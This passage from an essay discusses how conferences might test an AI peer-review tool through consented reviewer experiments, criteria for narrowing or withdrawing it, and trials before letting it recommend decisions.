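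Reviewers also need to know what they are agreeing to. The organisers can tell them that some papers contain deliberate errors without identifying the papers, and explain everything at the end. The warning will probably make both groups search harder, so the experiment may underestimate overreliance in ordinary reviewing. At four hours each, 260 reviews would take more than 1,000 hours. The reviewers are volunteers who are already short of time, so paying them seems fair. Venues should not see individual results, or reviewers will reasonably worry about losing a place on a committee because they missed an error.

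A live conference could collect similar evidence without adding anything false. When the tool finds a serious flaw and a person confirms it, the organisers would leave it out of the report, give that report to some reviewers and no report to others, and compare how often each group finds the flaw. They would then tell the authors in time for a reply and the area chair before the decision. The organisers would knowingly be giving some reviewers incomplete reports, so reviewers would have to consent in advance. The flaws the tool finds might also be easier for people to find than the ones it misses.

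### When to change the tool's role

A venue should decide which results would change its policy before it sees them, because organisers who have invested in a tool will be tempted to explain away unfavourable results.

Some test results would be reasons to narrow the tool's role. If audits show that the tool checks references reliably but is often wrong about proofs, the venue can keep the reference check and send the findings about proofs only to authors. If the tool does badly in one field, the venue can stop using it there. If reviewers overlook more errors after reading the tool's report, the venue can show it to only one reviewer or only the editor, then repeat the test.

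The venue should take the tool out of the review process if panels still find fewer serious errors with it after these changes, or if authors can easily make serious findings disappear without fixing the problems. If manuscripts leak, the venue should stop using the tool immediately, however good its reports are. If area chairs let most wrong findings stand, the venue should give them more time or fewer findings to check, and withdraw the tool if that doesn't help.

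Accurate findings would justify using the tool for more kinds of checks, but not for recommendations, because finding problems and weighing them are different abilities. The sealed AI ratings are a better guide to whether recommendations are justified. A conference could repeat the NeurIPS experiment with two independent committees and test whether adding the AI rating to the first committee's scores predicts the second committee's decisions better than adding another human score does. Neither committee would see the rating, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of tests on past decisions.

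An AI system could still do well on that test by repeating the committees' mistakes. Its ratings should therefore also help predict which papers are later shown to be wrong by corrections, retractions or failed replications. This evidence would take years to collect. The ratings would also need to stay accurate for unusual papers and for papers that an LLM has rewritten to raise their ratings.

If the ratings pass, the next step is a randomised trial in a mock conference, using papers whose main flaws the organisers know. Some area chairs would see only the AI system's findings, and others would also see a recommendation. For a few papers, the organisers would deliberately make the recommendation wrong. If the recommendations led to better decisions overall and area chairs usually rejected the wrong recommendations, a venue would have good reason to let AI recommend decisions about whether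 papers are sound.

Passing these tests would not be enough for recommendations about a paper's importance. Baumann and colleagues object that acceptance is partly a community's choice about its own direction, and that would still be true if an AI system passed every test. The members of the field would have to decide how much of that choice to give up.
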